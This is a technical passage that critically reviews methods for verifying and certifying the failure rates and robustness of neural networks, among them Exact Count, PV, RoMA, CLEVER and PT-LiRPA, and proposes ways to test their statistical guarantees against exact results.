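### Computing the rate exactly

Exact Count, an algorithm that Marzari, Corsi, Cicalese and Farinelli published in 2023, splits the region into parts until each part is entirely safe or entirely failing, then adds up the volumes of the failing parts. If the parts are boxes and the boundary between safe and failing points is slanted, some boxes always remain undecided, and the answer is exact only up to their total volume.

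The toy network at ε = 0.4 illustrates this, assuming a perfect verdict on each box. With 16 divisions on each side, one of the 256 boxes fails completely and five straddle the boundary, so the failure rate is between 0.39% and 2.34%. With 64 divisions, it is between 0.95% and 1.44%. With 256 divisions, the bounds are 0.12 percentage points apart.

Each time we halve the cell width along every axis, the undecided volume also halves, but the number of undecided cells grows by a factor of about 2^(d−1) for d inputs. That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 512 for ten.

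*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a faster algorithm of this kind, PV. It starts with the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of a safe output. At each step, it takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability and computes bounds on the margin in each, many at a time on a graphics card. PV raises the lower bound by the probability of the boxes it proves safe, reduces the upper bound by the probability of those it proves to fail, and splits the rest. The bounds are valid whenever it stops, and it works with any input distribution for which the probability of a box has a formula.

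A revised version of the paper, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), proves that the two bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions. PV has two limitations as a source of ground truth. The convergence proof doesn't cover the rule for choosing which input to split that performed best in the experiments, although the bounds are still valid with it. PV also doesn't account for floating-point rounding when it adds up the probabilities.

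In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully. Their program samples points near the boundary between safe and failing outputs, fits a regression tree to them, and uses the tree's branches as the new boxes. Sampling only determines where to cut, and a sound bounding method then checks each box, so an unlucky sample slows the program without making its results wrong. The program replaces the unbounded Gaussian input space with a large box that holds, for example, 99.999% of the probability. The remaining 0.001% stays undecided, so checking a failure rate of one in a million would need a larger box.

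*BaB-prob* splits on the states of the ReLUs instead of on the inputs. In the toy network, this gives the exact answer after two splits, because the margin is then linear in each case and the failures form a polygon whose area is 1/84 of the box. With hundreds of inputs and Gaussian noise, there is no simple formula for the probability of the corresponding shapes, so BaB-prob estimates it by sampling. Nearly all of its answers have a confidence above 99.99%, which is high enough to label instances when testing a 99% certificate but does not make the answers proofs.

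The following table shows how far these methods reach.

| Method | What it splits | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Count | Input region | Six small synthetic networks in 4 to 62 minutes; no answer for ACAS Xu networks in 24 hours |
| PV | Input region | An ACAS Xu robustness study in 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the older tool SpaceScanner |
| Probabilistic hulls | Input region, guided by samples | ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound |
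| BaB-prob | ReLU states | 57% of CIFAR-100 image instances with 3,072 inputs, within 120 seconds each |

The BaB-prob experiments also compare the two kinds of splitting. Each method had to decide whether the network is right with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise. On the ACAS Xu instances, which have five inputs, PV answered 92% within the time limit and the better version of BaB-prob answered 48%. On CIFAR-100, PV answered 7%. PROVEN answered 10% of the ACAS Xu instances and 49% of the CIFAR-100 ones, taking a fraction of a second on each.

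The researchers also compared the tools on 60 tiny random networks without a time limit. PV and both versions of BaB-prob gave the right answer every time. PROVEN proved 9 of the 49 true claims and gave no answer on the others. The reference answers, even for the exact methods, were estimates from a sampling program with a stated error below 0.1 percentage points.

### RoMA against Exact Count

Levy and colleagues ran RoMA and their own implementation of Exact Count on seven synthetic networks and on five ACAS Xu networks with the property φ₂. Converted from robustness to violation rates, the results were:

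| Network | Exact rate | RoMA's estimate | Error in percentage points | Exact Count's time | RoMA's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 | 794 s | 487 s |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 | 374 s | 458 s |
| Model_2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 | 211 s | 466 s |
| Model_5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| Model_5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 | 3,696 s | 486 s |
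| Model_5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 | 3,561 s | 444 s |
| Model_10_76 | None | 77.22% | Unknown | Over 24 h | 465 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | None | 0.82% | Unknown | Over 24 h | 775 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.3 | None | 1.76% | Unknown | Over 24 h | 638 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.4 | None | 1.04% | Unknown | Over 24 h | 915 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.5 | None | 1.91% | Unknown | Over 24 h | 679 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | None | 2.79% | Unknown | Over 24 h | 616 s |

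The names of the synthetic networks appear to give the number of inputs and the approximate violation rate. If so, Exact Count took minutes for two inputs, about an hour for five and more than a day for ten, which fits the growth described above.

RoMA's error is at most one percentage point for the six networks with an exact violation rate, as the paper claims. RoMA underestimated the rate for four of them, including the two with the largest errors. For Model_5_09, its estimate was about an eleventh below the exact rate.

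All six exact rates are between about 10% and 95%, a range where plain sampling works well. RoMA's average error was 0.43 percentage points, the same as counting failures among about 5,600 random points would give. RoMA took about eight minutes per network. Webb and colleagues ran ten billion random points through their small network in three minutes, enough to measure a 50% rate to within about 0.001 percentage points. The hardware and networks differ, but the comparison shows no advantage for RoMA's normal curve over counting.

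The normal curve might be useful for rare failures, where counting needs too many draws, but none of the six networks tests this. For rare failures, an error measured in percentage points would also look small even if the estimate were far off. In the toy network at ε = 0.35, the normal curve gives a rate of 0.0027% and the true rate is 0.033%. The error is only 0.03 percentage points, but the estimate is about a twelfth of the true rate.

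Levy and colleagues also compared estimated and exact rates for the sentiment classifiers, this time replacing single characters to imitate typing errors. The scores failed the normality test even after the power transformation, but the number of possible replacements is finite, so the researchers could try them all. Using 500 sentences with 500 altered copies of each, they estimated that the two versions of the model were correct 94.44% and 93.94% of the time. The full counts gave 94.61% and 93.84%. Failures were again common, at 5% to 6%.

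### How a regulation paper cites the result

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and that developers use RoMA to show their system meets it. They cite the comparison with Exact Count as evidence, writing that RoMA's error of less than one percent confirms that statistical methods can provide the "highly accurate, quantitative safety assurances" that critical applications need.

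Exact Count timed out on all five ACAS Xu cases, so the close agreement they report comes entirely from the six synthetic networks. Their summary, however, names the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons, as an example of networks small enough for an exact count.

The paper then applies the method to an automatic emergency braking system, with a target of one failure per billion operating hours. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion. The units also differ, because RoMA estimates a probability per perturbed input, while the target is per hour, and a car's camera delivers many images an hour.

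Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, this gives 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 1,300 years at the speed Webb and colleagues reached on their tiny network. Plain sampling would need 4.6 billion draws without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. At 0.003 seconds per draw, the average Baluta and colleagues report for large image classifiers, those draws would take about 160 days for one input.

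The inequality also covers only part of the error. Levy and Perl use it for gRoMA, which averages RoMA's estimates over many inputs, to limit the error that comes from sampling the inputs. It does not correct errors in the individual estimates. If the normal curve underestimates the rate at most inputs, the average will be too low however many inputs the tester draws.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method depends on normally distributed scores and that industry has not yet adopted it. If the scores fail the normality test, they recommend narrowing the set of perturbations or counting exhaustively. They describe the braking system as a proof of concept and call for a full test on a real system.

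### The missing ACAS Xu rates

RoMA's five ACAS Xu estimates, from 0.82% to 2.79%, are the lowest in the table and the only ones without an exact rate. An error of one percentage point, the largest found on the synthetic networks, would exceed the lowest of these estimates.

Newer exact methods are fast enough to fill this gap. PV completed the robustness study on ACAS Xu networks in seconds, and its revised paper also reports counts of a neural network controller's safety violations under uniformly distributed inputs, the quantity Exact Count computes. The published comparisons of PV are with verification tools such as ProVe_SLR, a specialized program for uniform inputs, not with RoMA. A tester would have to run PV on the same five networks with the same property and check whether RoMA's values fall between PV's bounds. Bounds 0.1 percentage points apart would be narrow enough to show an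 error of the size found on Model_5_09. The 95% threshold in the BaB-prob experiments would not help, because all five estimated failure rates are below 5% and a "yes" would be consistent with all of them.

Random sampling is enough to measure rates of this size. Ten million uniform draws would estimate a rate of 0.82% with a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points. An exact method is needed when failures are too rare to count by sampling.

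### Testing certificates close to their threshold

The choice of instances also decides whether a test of a certificate for "at most κ" can fail. The simple 459-point certifier for a rate of at most 1% gives these results on the toy network:

| Half-width ε | Exact rate | Is the certificate true? | Chance that the certifier issues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.033% | Yes | 86% |
| 0.394 | 0.99% | Yes | 1% |
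| 0.40 | 1.19% | No | 0.4% |
| 0.45 | 3.23% | No | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.50 | 5.59% | No | 3 in a trillion |

The certifier is most likely to issue a false certificate when the true rate is just above 1%. On Model_5_09, the synthetic network with the lowest rate, the chance is about 5 × 10⁻²³. A test on this network could therefore miss a serious fault in the certifier. If a bug made the certifier use only 100 of its 459 points, the chance of a false certificate would still be about one in 70,000 on this network, but it would be 30% at a true rate of 1.19%.

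A tester can find suitable instances by adjusting ε. The tester starts with a network that has few input dimensions and a point that it classifies correctly, uses PV to bound the violation rate at several values of ε, and picks one where the lower bound is slightly above κ, such as 1.1% for κ = 1%. At that ε, a certificate of "at most 1%" is certainly false. If κ falls between PV's two bounds, the tester has to run PV longer or treat the instance as unsettled. The tester then runs the certifier many times with fresh random numbers, using the run counts from the previous section, to estimate how often it errs.

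For methods such as RoMA and multilevel splitting, which return an estimate instead of a bound, the tester should report the ratio of the estimate to the exact rate. The instances should cover a wide range of rates, for example one each near 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Rare failures are not necessarily harder for the exact methods, and the network's number of inputs is a much greater obstacle. In the toy network at ε = 0.35, halving each axis ten times leaves only 54 of about a million cells undecided and determines the rate of 0.033% to within about 0.005 percentage points. A program that splits only undecided boxes would examine a few hundred boxes if its bounds were tight.

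For networks with more than about ten inputs, the planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues can extend the test of multilevel splitting, although the exact violation rates are unknown. Multilevel splitting needs the margin to fall gradually toward the failures so that the surviving points can follow it down. A planted pocket less than a thousandth of a unit wide, in a box one unit across, may provide almost no slope. Before the test, the tester has to decide whether a returned rate of zero certifies that no counterexample exists or only that the rate is below the preset minimum.

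## Checking extreme-value certificates against exact minima and verdicts

A sample without failures does not show how far the true minimum of the margin lies below the smallest sampled value. Certifiers that count failures avoid this question by claiming only that the violation rate is low. Others infer from the lowest few sampled values that no failure exists anywhere in the region, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Testers can check this inference wherever an exact method can compute the minimum.

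### What a sample guarantees without further assumptions

Samuel Wilks worked out in 1942 how much of a population lies beyond the extremes of a sample. For n independent uniform points, the earlier miss formula gives confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at most a share 1 − R of the region has a margin below the smallest sampled one. Reaching 99% confidence for R = 99.9% takes 4,603 points.

A method that needs both a lower and an upper limit can miss values at either end. To see what this costs, rank all points of the region by value and place the ranks on a line from 0 to 1. The samples cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and any two gaps together have the same distribution as the first two. The first two gaps add up to more than 1 − R only if at most one sample lands in the first stretch of that length, which has probability Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹. The confidence for a two-sided interval is therefore

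1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ

With 4,603 points this is 94.4%, and reaching 99% takes 6,636 points.

PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, estimates the range of each neuron's input from the lowest and highest sampled values. Their lemma gives this two-sided interval a confidence of 1 − Rⁿ, which is the formula for a one-sided bound, so an interval with a stated confidence of 99% can have a true confidence of 94.4%. They also state that 10,000 samples are enough for R = 99.9% and 99% confidence on their toy network, but their formula gives about 24,000 per neuron when applied to its four hidden neurons.

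### Inferring a minimum that no sample reached

Even a correct tolerance limit leaves out a small share of the region. To cover the whole region, we need an assumption about how rare values close to the minimum are. Let l* be the true minimum, and suppose the share of the region with values within t of l* is proportional to tᵃ when t is small. If a linear function of two inputs has its lowest point at a corner of the box, the points with values within t of the minimum form a small triangle with area proportional to t², so a = 2. With d inputs, a corner minimum usually gives a = d, and a minimum at the bottom of a smooth bowl inside the region gives a = d/2.

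Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the lowest and second-lowest sampled values. Exactly one sample lies below Y₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the part of the region with values below Y₂. The share of the region below Y₁, divided by the share below Y₂, is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. By the assumption, this ratio is ((Y₁ − l*)/(Y₂ − l*))ᵃ. With probability 1 − p it is at most 1 − p, so

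(Y₁ − l*)/(Y₂ − l*) ≤ (1 − p)^(1/a)

Solving for l* gives a lower limit for the unseen minimum:

l* ≥ Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1)

The certifier subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two lowest samples. For a = 2, the multiple is about 18 when the allowed error p is 10% and 198 when p is 1%. For small p it is roughly a/p, so reducing p tenfold makes the correction about ten times larger.

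de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, derives this interval from a 1981 result of Laurens de Haan and tries it on six functions of two variables with known minima. With 10,000 points on one of them, Beale's function, whose minimum is 0, the average 90% interval ran from −0.041 to 0.005. The average 99% interval started at −0.50.

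These results are averages over 1,000 runs, which can hide misses, and de Carvalho does not report how many of the intervals contained the true minimum. Easom's function, another of the six, is almost flat except for a narrow well whose minimum is −1. With 10,000 points spread over the search area, about 46% of runs have no point within distance 1 of the minimum. If the two lowest values in such a run are nearly equal and close to zero, the interval excludes −1, even though the average 90% interval, from −2.33 to −0.33, contains it. A counterexample planted in a neural network creates the same problem.

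### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, which applies extreme-value theory to the network's gradients. If the margin at x₀ is m(x₀) and changes at a rate of at most L nearby, it stays positive up to a distance of m(x₀)/L. The largest rate of change nearby, the local Lipschitz constant, is hard to compute for a large network. CLEVER samples points around x₀, records the largest gradient sizes, fits an extreme-value distribution to them, and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of L. The method doesn't require an attack and works on networks for ImageNet, a large photo dataset.

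On the toy network, we can calculate both the CLEVER score and the exact radius by hand. For a box, we measure a gradient's size by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. At (0, 1), the margin is 6 and the gradient is (1, 6), of size 7. Where the third ReLU is active, the gradient is (−27, 14), of size 41. This region covers one-seventh of a box of half-width 0.4, so a reasonable sample gives a largest gradient size of L = 41 and a score of 6/41, or 0.146. The exact radius is 14/41, or 0.341.

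The score is a valid but loose lower bound here. It would stay below the exact radius for any estimate of L above 17.6, which is less than half the true value. A tester who only compares scores with exact radii can therefore miss serious errors in the estimate of L, and should also compare the estimate with the exact L. A sample of ten points misses the steeper part in 21% of runs. The estimate is then 7, and CLEVER caps the resulting score of 6/7 at 0.4, the half-width of the sampled box, which is still above the exact radius.

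Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate may not itself be a bound. The estimate can fail because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give no useful information about how its output changes. For example, suppose we round both inputs of the toy network to the nearest 0.01. The output then changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would estimate L as zero and return the largest score it allows, although the exact radius changes only from 0.341 to 0.345.

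Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They keep the rounding step when running the network but replace it with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. In the rounded toy network, treating the rounding as if it left the input unchanged restores the gradients of size 7 and 41 and the score of 0.146. The paper demonstrates the method on a 121-layer ImageNet network and proposes a second score, based on a new guarantee, for twice-differentiable classifiers.

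This solves the problem when the user knows which step masks the gradient and can approximate it. The general objection still applies, because the score depends on a sampled estimate of L. CLEVER also gives no error probability for its score, so a tester can't check it against a confidence level. A tester can instead measure how often the score exceeds the exact radius and by what factor.

### How PT-LiRPA reaches a verdict

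PT-LiRPA does attach a confidence level, usually 99%, to a claim that covers the whole region. It is a modified version of the straight-line bounding method used by α,β-CROWN, which gives a higher lower bound on the margin when the limits on each ReLU's input are narrower. PT-LiRPA estimates these limits from samples instead of proving them:

1. Run an attack, and return "not robust" if it finds a counterexample.
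2. Draw 350,000 uniform points from the region, run them through the network and record every neuron's input.
3. For each neuron, take the lowest and highest value and widen the interval at both ends with an extreme-value correction.
4. Use these limits to place the straight lines and compute a lower bound on the margin.
5. If the bound is positive, return "robust". Otherwise, split the problem, draw new samples for each part and repeat.

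If all the limits are right, the straight-line bound is valid everywhere in the region. By the earlier formula, the probability that they are all right is at least 1 − 2mp.

The toy network at ε = 0.35 shows how limits that are too narrow can produce a false certificate. The input of the third ReLU, w, ranges from −10.3 to 2.3. With these exact limits, the lower bound on the margin is −0.35, which is the true minimum. If the sampled upper limit falls short of 2.3 by more than about 0.21, the bound becomes positive and the program returns "robust". With 1,000 sample points, no correction and no attack, the program makes this error when no sample lands in a triangle that covers 0.08% of the box, which happens in about 45% of runs.

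A certifier that only checks the same 1,000 samples for failures would find none in about 72% of runs. PT-LiRPA does better because it can detect that a neuron's input gets close to a dangerous value even if no sampled point fails. This advantage depends on how far the sampled limits are from the true ones.

### The toy network by hand

Marzari and colleagues work through their method on the toy network at ε = 2, where a runs from −2 to 2 and b from −1 to 3. The exact margin over this box ranges from −33 to 132/7, or about 18.857. The maximum is at (6/7, 3), on the line a = 2b/7, which bounds the region where u and v are active and w is not. The margin in that region is a + 6b. The minimum is at (2, 1.5), in the region where all three are active and the margin is −27a + 14b.

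The table compares the exact ranges with the intervals they report from 10,000 samples, before and after the correction.

| Quantity | Exact range | Sampled range | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of u, 2a + b | −5 to 7 | −4.96 to 6.97 | −5.02 to 6.99 |
| Input of v, −3a + 4b | −10 to 18 | −9.91 to 17.98 | −10.00 to 18.10 |
| Input of w, 4u − 2v | −36 to 22 | −35.96 to 21.9 | −36.21 to 22.28 |
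| 2u + v | 0 to 20 | 0 to 19.91 | 0 to 19.92 |
| Margin | −33 to 18.857 | −32.82 to 18.8 | −34.02 to 18.83 |

The corrected range of the margin misses the true maximum by about 0.03. Marzari and colleagues note this and cite it as a reason to combine sampling with linear bounds instead of sampling the output directly. Two of the hidden limits are also too narrow, at 6.99 instead of 7 and 19.92 instead of 20.

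The final bound still holds. With the corrected limits, the upper line for w is 0.381 × (4u − 2v) + 13.79. Substituting it into the margin, dropping the positive term in v and using the upper line for u gives

m ≥ −0.609 × (2a + b) − 30.64

The largest value of 2a + b is 7, so the bound is −34.91. This is below the exact minimum of −33 and much tighter than the original method's −42. The bound holds despite the errors in the limits because the straight lines have slack of their own. A correct final bound is therefore not evidence that the limits behind it are correct.

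The article also claims to prove a separate worst-case limit on how far the lowest sample can be from the true minimum, but its own example contradicts it. The lowest sampled input of v is −9.91 and the exact minimum is −10. The printed formula gives a shortfall this large a probability of at most 0.004%, but the actual probability is about 81%. The formula uses the full area of a disc around the minimum, but the minimum is at a corner of the box, so only a quarter of the disc is inside. It also omits the division by the area of the box. Marzari and colleagues mention that the disc may be cut off but do not change the formula. PT-LiRPA's verdicts do not use this limit.

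### An exponent that appears to be inverted

The extreme-value correction in the article is

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

The exponent is −a in both the preprint and the journal version of Marzari and colleagues' paper, but the derivation above and De Carvalho both give −1/a. Marzari and colleagues define a through the limiting distribution 1 − exp(−xᵃ), which corresponds to a share proportional to tᵃ, and their formula for estimating a from the sample gives the same quantity. A different definition of a therefore doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the exponent should be −1/a.

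The mistake makes the correction too small when a is greater than 1. With the printed formula, the limit holds with probability (1 − p)^(a²) instead of 1 − p. A stated probability of 99% is actually 96% for a = 2, 78% for a = 5 and 8% for a = 16.

The program may use the right exponent even though the article does not. The article's code repository, *ProbVerNet*, still listed the PT-LiRPA code as "coming soon" in November 2025, a month before the article appeared. Anyone who tests the program should check the exponent first. They should also check the labels, because the repository's description uses "SAT" for robust and "UNSAT" for not robust, the reverse of the competition's usage.

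### What the stated 99% requires

A second problem is the value of p. One experiment on digit classifiers used p = 1%, which gives no overall guarantee for a network with 1,024 neurons. A 99% guarantee for that network requires 2 × 1,024 × p ≤ 1%, so p can be at most about 0.000005. For the later experiments, including the radius and competition results, the article states that 1 − 2mp is at least 99% but does not give p.

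Setting p to 0.000005 would make the corrections so large that the limits would be useless. On the 2×[1024] ReLU digit classifier, the average correction at p = 1% was 8.8% of the smallest sampled value. The smaller p multiplies the correction by about 2,000, so the average would be some 180 times the smallest sampled value.

In the same article, Marzari and colleagues varied the confidence per limit, 1 − p, from 80% to 99.9% on this network. Above 99.5%, their bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN, the sound method they were meant to improve on. Even the smallest p they tested, 0.1%, is about 200 times too large for a 99% guarantee. Yet their radius results for the same network, at a stated confidence of 99%, are much better than those of the sound methods. Either the radius experiments used a larger p than the guarantee requires, or the program does something that the article does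 not describe.

The toy example has a similar discrepancy. The corrections for the inputs of u and v are between 0.02 and 0.12, whereas the printed formula would typically give corrections between 2 and 6 with 10,000 points and p = 1%. The article does not state which p the example used.

The bound 2mp is a worst case because it sums over all neurons. Many neurons never change state in the region, so an error in their limits does no harm, and errors in different neurons tend to occur together. The true chance of a false certificate could therefore be far below 2mp, but the theorem doesn't prove this, so the evidence for 99% has to come from tests.

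### Neurons whose exact limits are free

A tester can check many of the sampled limits without a complete verifier. The input of a neuron in the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over a box. A first hidden layer with 1,024 neurons has 2,048 exact limits per image, a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. At p = 1%, no more than about 20 of the corresponding sampled limits should be too narrow on average.

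The following calculation suggests how such a test might turn out. It uses 350,000 samples and a neuron that adds up its inputs, each between −1 and 1. The last two columns show approximately how often the corrected upper limit is too low when *p* is 1% and *a* is estimated from the sample, as in the article.

| Inputs | Exact maximum | Typical highest sample | Too low, exponent −a | Too low, exponent −1/a |
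|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.996 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 11% | 2% |
| 16 | 16 | 10 | 36% | 6% |
| 784 | 784 | 75 | 99% | About half |

The corrected exponent gives roughly the stated error rate with two inputs, but neither it nor the original does with 784, the number of pixels in a digit image. The power law holds only near the minimum or maximum, and none of the 350,000 samples comes close. The samples look like the tail of a normal distribution, which has no end point to estimate. A trained neuron with a few dominant weights would behave more like one with fewer inputs, so the error rates for real networks could be lower.

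Sampling can't improve the limits in the first layer, because the sound method already computes those exactly. A sampled limit there is either wider, which makes the bound looser, or too narrow and therefore wrong. Any legitimate gain has to come from deeper layers, where the sound limits are loose. If the name 2×[1024] counts the output layer, as is common for these digit classifiers, that network has only one hidden layer. Sampling's entire advantage over the sound method on that network would then come from limits that are too narrow. The resulting certificates could still be true because of the slack in the straight lines, but the theorem would not support them.

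Marzari and colleagues report a "mean error" for the estimated limits, which falls from 10.2% with 10,000 samples to 8.3% with 350,000. This is the size of the correction, not the distance from the exact limit, so it does not measure accuracy. They also used it to choose how many low values the program estimates *a* from, picking a number that made the correction small and stable. A comparison with exact limits would have shown whether the correction was large enough.

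### One image checked by mixed-integer programming

The only comparison with exact minima on a trained network used the 2×[1024] digit classifier and one image. Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range of each of the ten class scores with mixed-integer programming. PT-LiRPA's intervals contained the exact range for all ten outputs and were narrower than α-CROWN's.

This is evidence that the bounds on this image were valid, but it covers very little. All ten intervals come from the same image and network, so they amount to about one independent trial. The instance was also easy. In the published bounds, the highest class score never falls below 36 and no other class scores above 15, so even a large error in the bounds would have left the verdict unchanged.

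The experiment with different confidence levels used the same exact ranges. Marzari and colleagues describe the bounds as sound even at p = 20%. If a fifth of the limits had been wrong, about 400 would have been too narrow, yet the output intervals still contained the exact ranges. The check therefore can't show whether p is well calibrated. Exact ranges for hidden neurons in the deeper layers would be more informative, and mixed-integer programming can also compute these on small networks.

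### Larger certified radii

In the next experiment, each method had to find the largest ε it could certify. The table gives the average over ten random images for each network. The baseline, CROWN, is a sound but incomplete verifier.

| Network | CROWN | PT-LiRPA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2×[1024], ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0558 | 1.6 |
| Digits 3×[1024], ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0665 | 2.1 |
| Digits 2×[1024], tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0295 | 1.6 |
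| Digits 3×[1024], tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0257 | 2.1 |
| Digits 4×[1024], sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0551 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR 5×[2048], ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0087 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0047 | 2.4 |

The ratios that Marzari and colleagues present as improvements would be improvements if the larger radii were true, but CROWN's results can't show that. A certifier that always answered "robust" would have the highest ratios. For the first network, CROWN proves that the exact radius is at least 0.0357 on average. The PT-LiRPA result of 0.0558 would be false if the exact average were 0.04 and true if it were 0.10.

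The article also compares the method with newer sound verifiers on three of the networks. On the first network, the method's radius is 1.60 times that of α-CROWN and 1.50 times that of the tighter GCP-CROWN. The tighter bound narrows the range in which the exact radius can lie but does not show whether the method's radius exceeds it. The other two probabilistic methods in the comparison, PROVEN and randomized smoothing, give different guarantees, so a larger radius than theirs does not answer this question either.

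Searching for the largest radius also weakens the stated confidence. The program calculated sampled limits 12 to 25 times per image, depending on the network. If all 25 calculations were at sizes above the exact radius and each had a 1% chance of producing a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate would be up to 22%. In practice, fewer of the sizes tried are above the exact radius, but a single false "robust" verdict is enough to make the reported radius too large.

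A counterexample at a smaller ε than a certified radius would refute that radius, so a first step that takes little compute is to run a strong attack at 0.95 times each radius. For the ReLU digit classifiers, comparing the certified radii with exact radii from the mixed-integer method would settle each case that the optimizer can solve. Ten images per network would be too few to confirm a 99% claim, but a single certified radius well above the exact value would be worth investigating.

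### The competition benchmarks

The last experiment added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on four benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 competitions.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: robust / not robust / unknown | With PT-LiRPA | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s and 16 s |
| TllVerifyBench | 15 / 17 / 0 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s and 92 s |
| CIFAR biasfield | 69 / 1 / 2 | 71 / 1 / 0 | 1,554 s and 409 s |
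| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 21 / 3 / 0 | 1,430 s and 426 s |
| All | 141 / 24 / 8 | 149 / 24 / 0 | |

α,β-CROWN settled 165 instances, and the totals with PT-LiRPA match on all of them. PT-LiRPA also answered "robust" on the eight instances that α,β-CROWN could not solve in time. Whether those eight answers are right depends on evidence from outside this comparison.

The article gives only totals for each benchmark, so we have to infer whether PT-LiRPA and α,β-CROWN agree on each instance. On ACAS Xu and TllVerifyBench, α,β-CROWN solved every instance, so PT-LiRPA's 20 "not robust" answers must be for the same 20 instances that α,β-CROWN found non-robust, provided that each came with a valid counterexample. On the other two benchmarks, PT-LiRPA could have found a counterexample on an instance α,β-CROWN left unsolved and wrongly certified a non-robust one, leaving the totals unchanged. This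 is unlikely, but a list of verdicts by instance would rule it out.

On the 141 robust instances, PT-LiRPA found every certificate that the sound verifier found. Only the 24 non-robust instances could have exposed a false certificate, and as calculated earlier, they can rule out only error rates above about 12%.

Even that assumes the attack, which PT-LiRPA repeats after each split, solved none of the 24. Marzari and colleagues do not report how many it solved. If it solved 20, the remaining four trials would rule out only error rates above 53%.

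The article says these results lose "only a 0.01%" of confidence, but going from 100% to 99% is a loss of 1%, a hundred times larger. For the biasfield networks, a 0.01% loss would also require the p of one in nine million calculated earlier, at which the corrections would be roughly 90,000 times larger than at p = 1%. The program solved this benchmark in about a quarter of the time that α,β-CROWN needed, which would be hard with the wide limits those corrections would produce.

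### What Marzari and colleagues concede, and a stronger test

Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume independent samples that represent the region well. Unlike Wilks's method, the extreme-value method has no formula for how many samples a given precision and confidence require, so they describe the balance between soundness and tightness as "more empirical". They also note that errors may compound in deeper layers because each layer depends on the one before.

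These caveats omit the problem that matters most for large inputs. De Haan's result holds in the limit of infinitely many samples, and the article doesn't test whether 350,000 samples are enough for the limit to apply.

A stronger test would start with the limits, because errors show up there first. For a ReLU digit classifier with two or three hidden layers, a tester can take the following steps:

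1. Calculate the exact limits of all first-layer neurons with interval arithmetic, and those of a random selection of deeper neurons with mixed-integer programming.
2. Run the sampling step with the p that the stated confidence requires, and count the sampled limits that are narrower than the exact ones. Repeat with fresh samples, because neurons that share a sample do not give independent results.
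3. Report the shortfalls by layer and by size. A limit that is too narrow by 0.1% rarely matters, but one that covers a quarter of the exact range can produce a false certificate.
4. Switch the attack off and run the complete certifier on instances with ε slightly above the exact radius, using the trial counts from the earlier protocol.
5. Repeat the last step with ε at 1.1, 1.5 and 2 times the exact radius. If the certifier still answers "robust" at 1.5 times the radius, slack in the linear bounds is not making up for the narrow limits.

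The last two steps need non-robust instances that a complete verifier can solve. They would show whether the slack is large enough on networks of that size, but not on a network with 9,408 inputs. The first two steps are still possible for the first layer of such a network, since interval arithmetic takes a fraction of a second at any size.

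## Checking randomized smoothing, which certifies a different classifier

PT-LiRPA's 99% confidence depends on an assumption about the network's extreme values. Randomized smoothing needs no such assumption, because it replaces the network with a classifier that can't change its answer abruptly. Cohen and colleagues define this smoothed classifier as returning the answer the network gives most often on noisy copies of the input. A tester therefore needs ground truth for the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

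### How a majority becomes a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability that the original network returns the most common class, A, on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority answer stays A at every point whose Euclidean distance from the input is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

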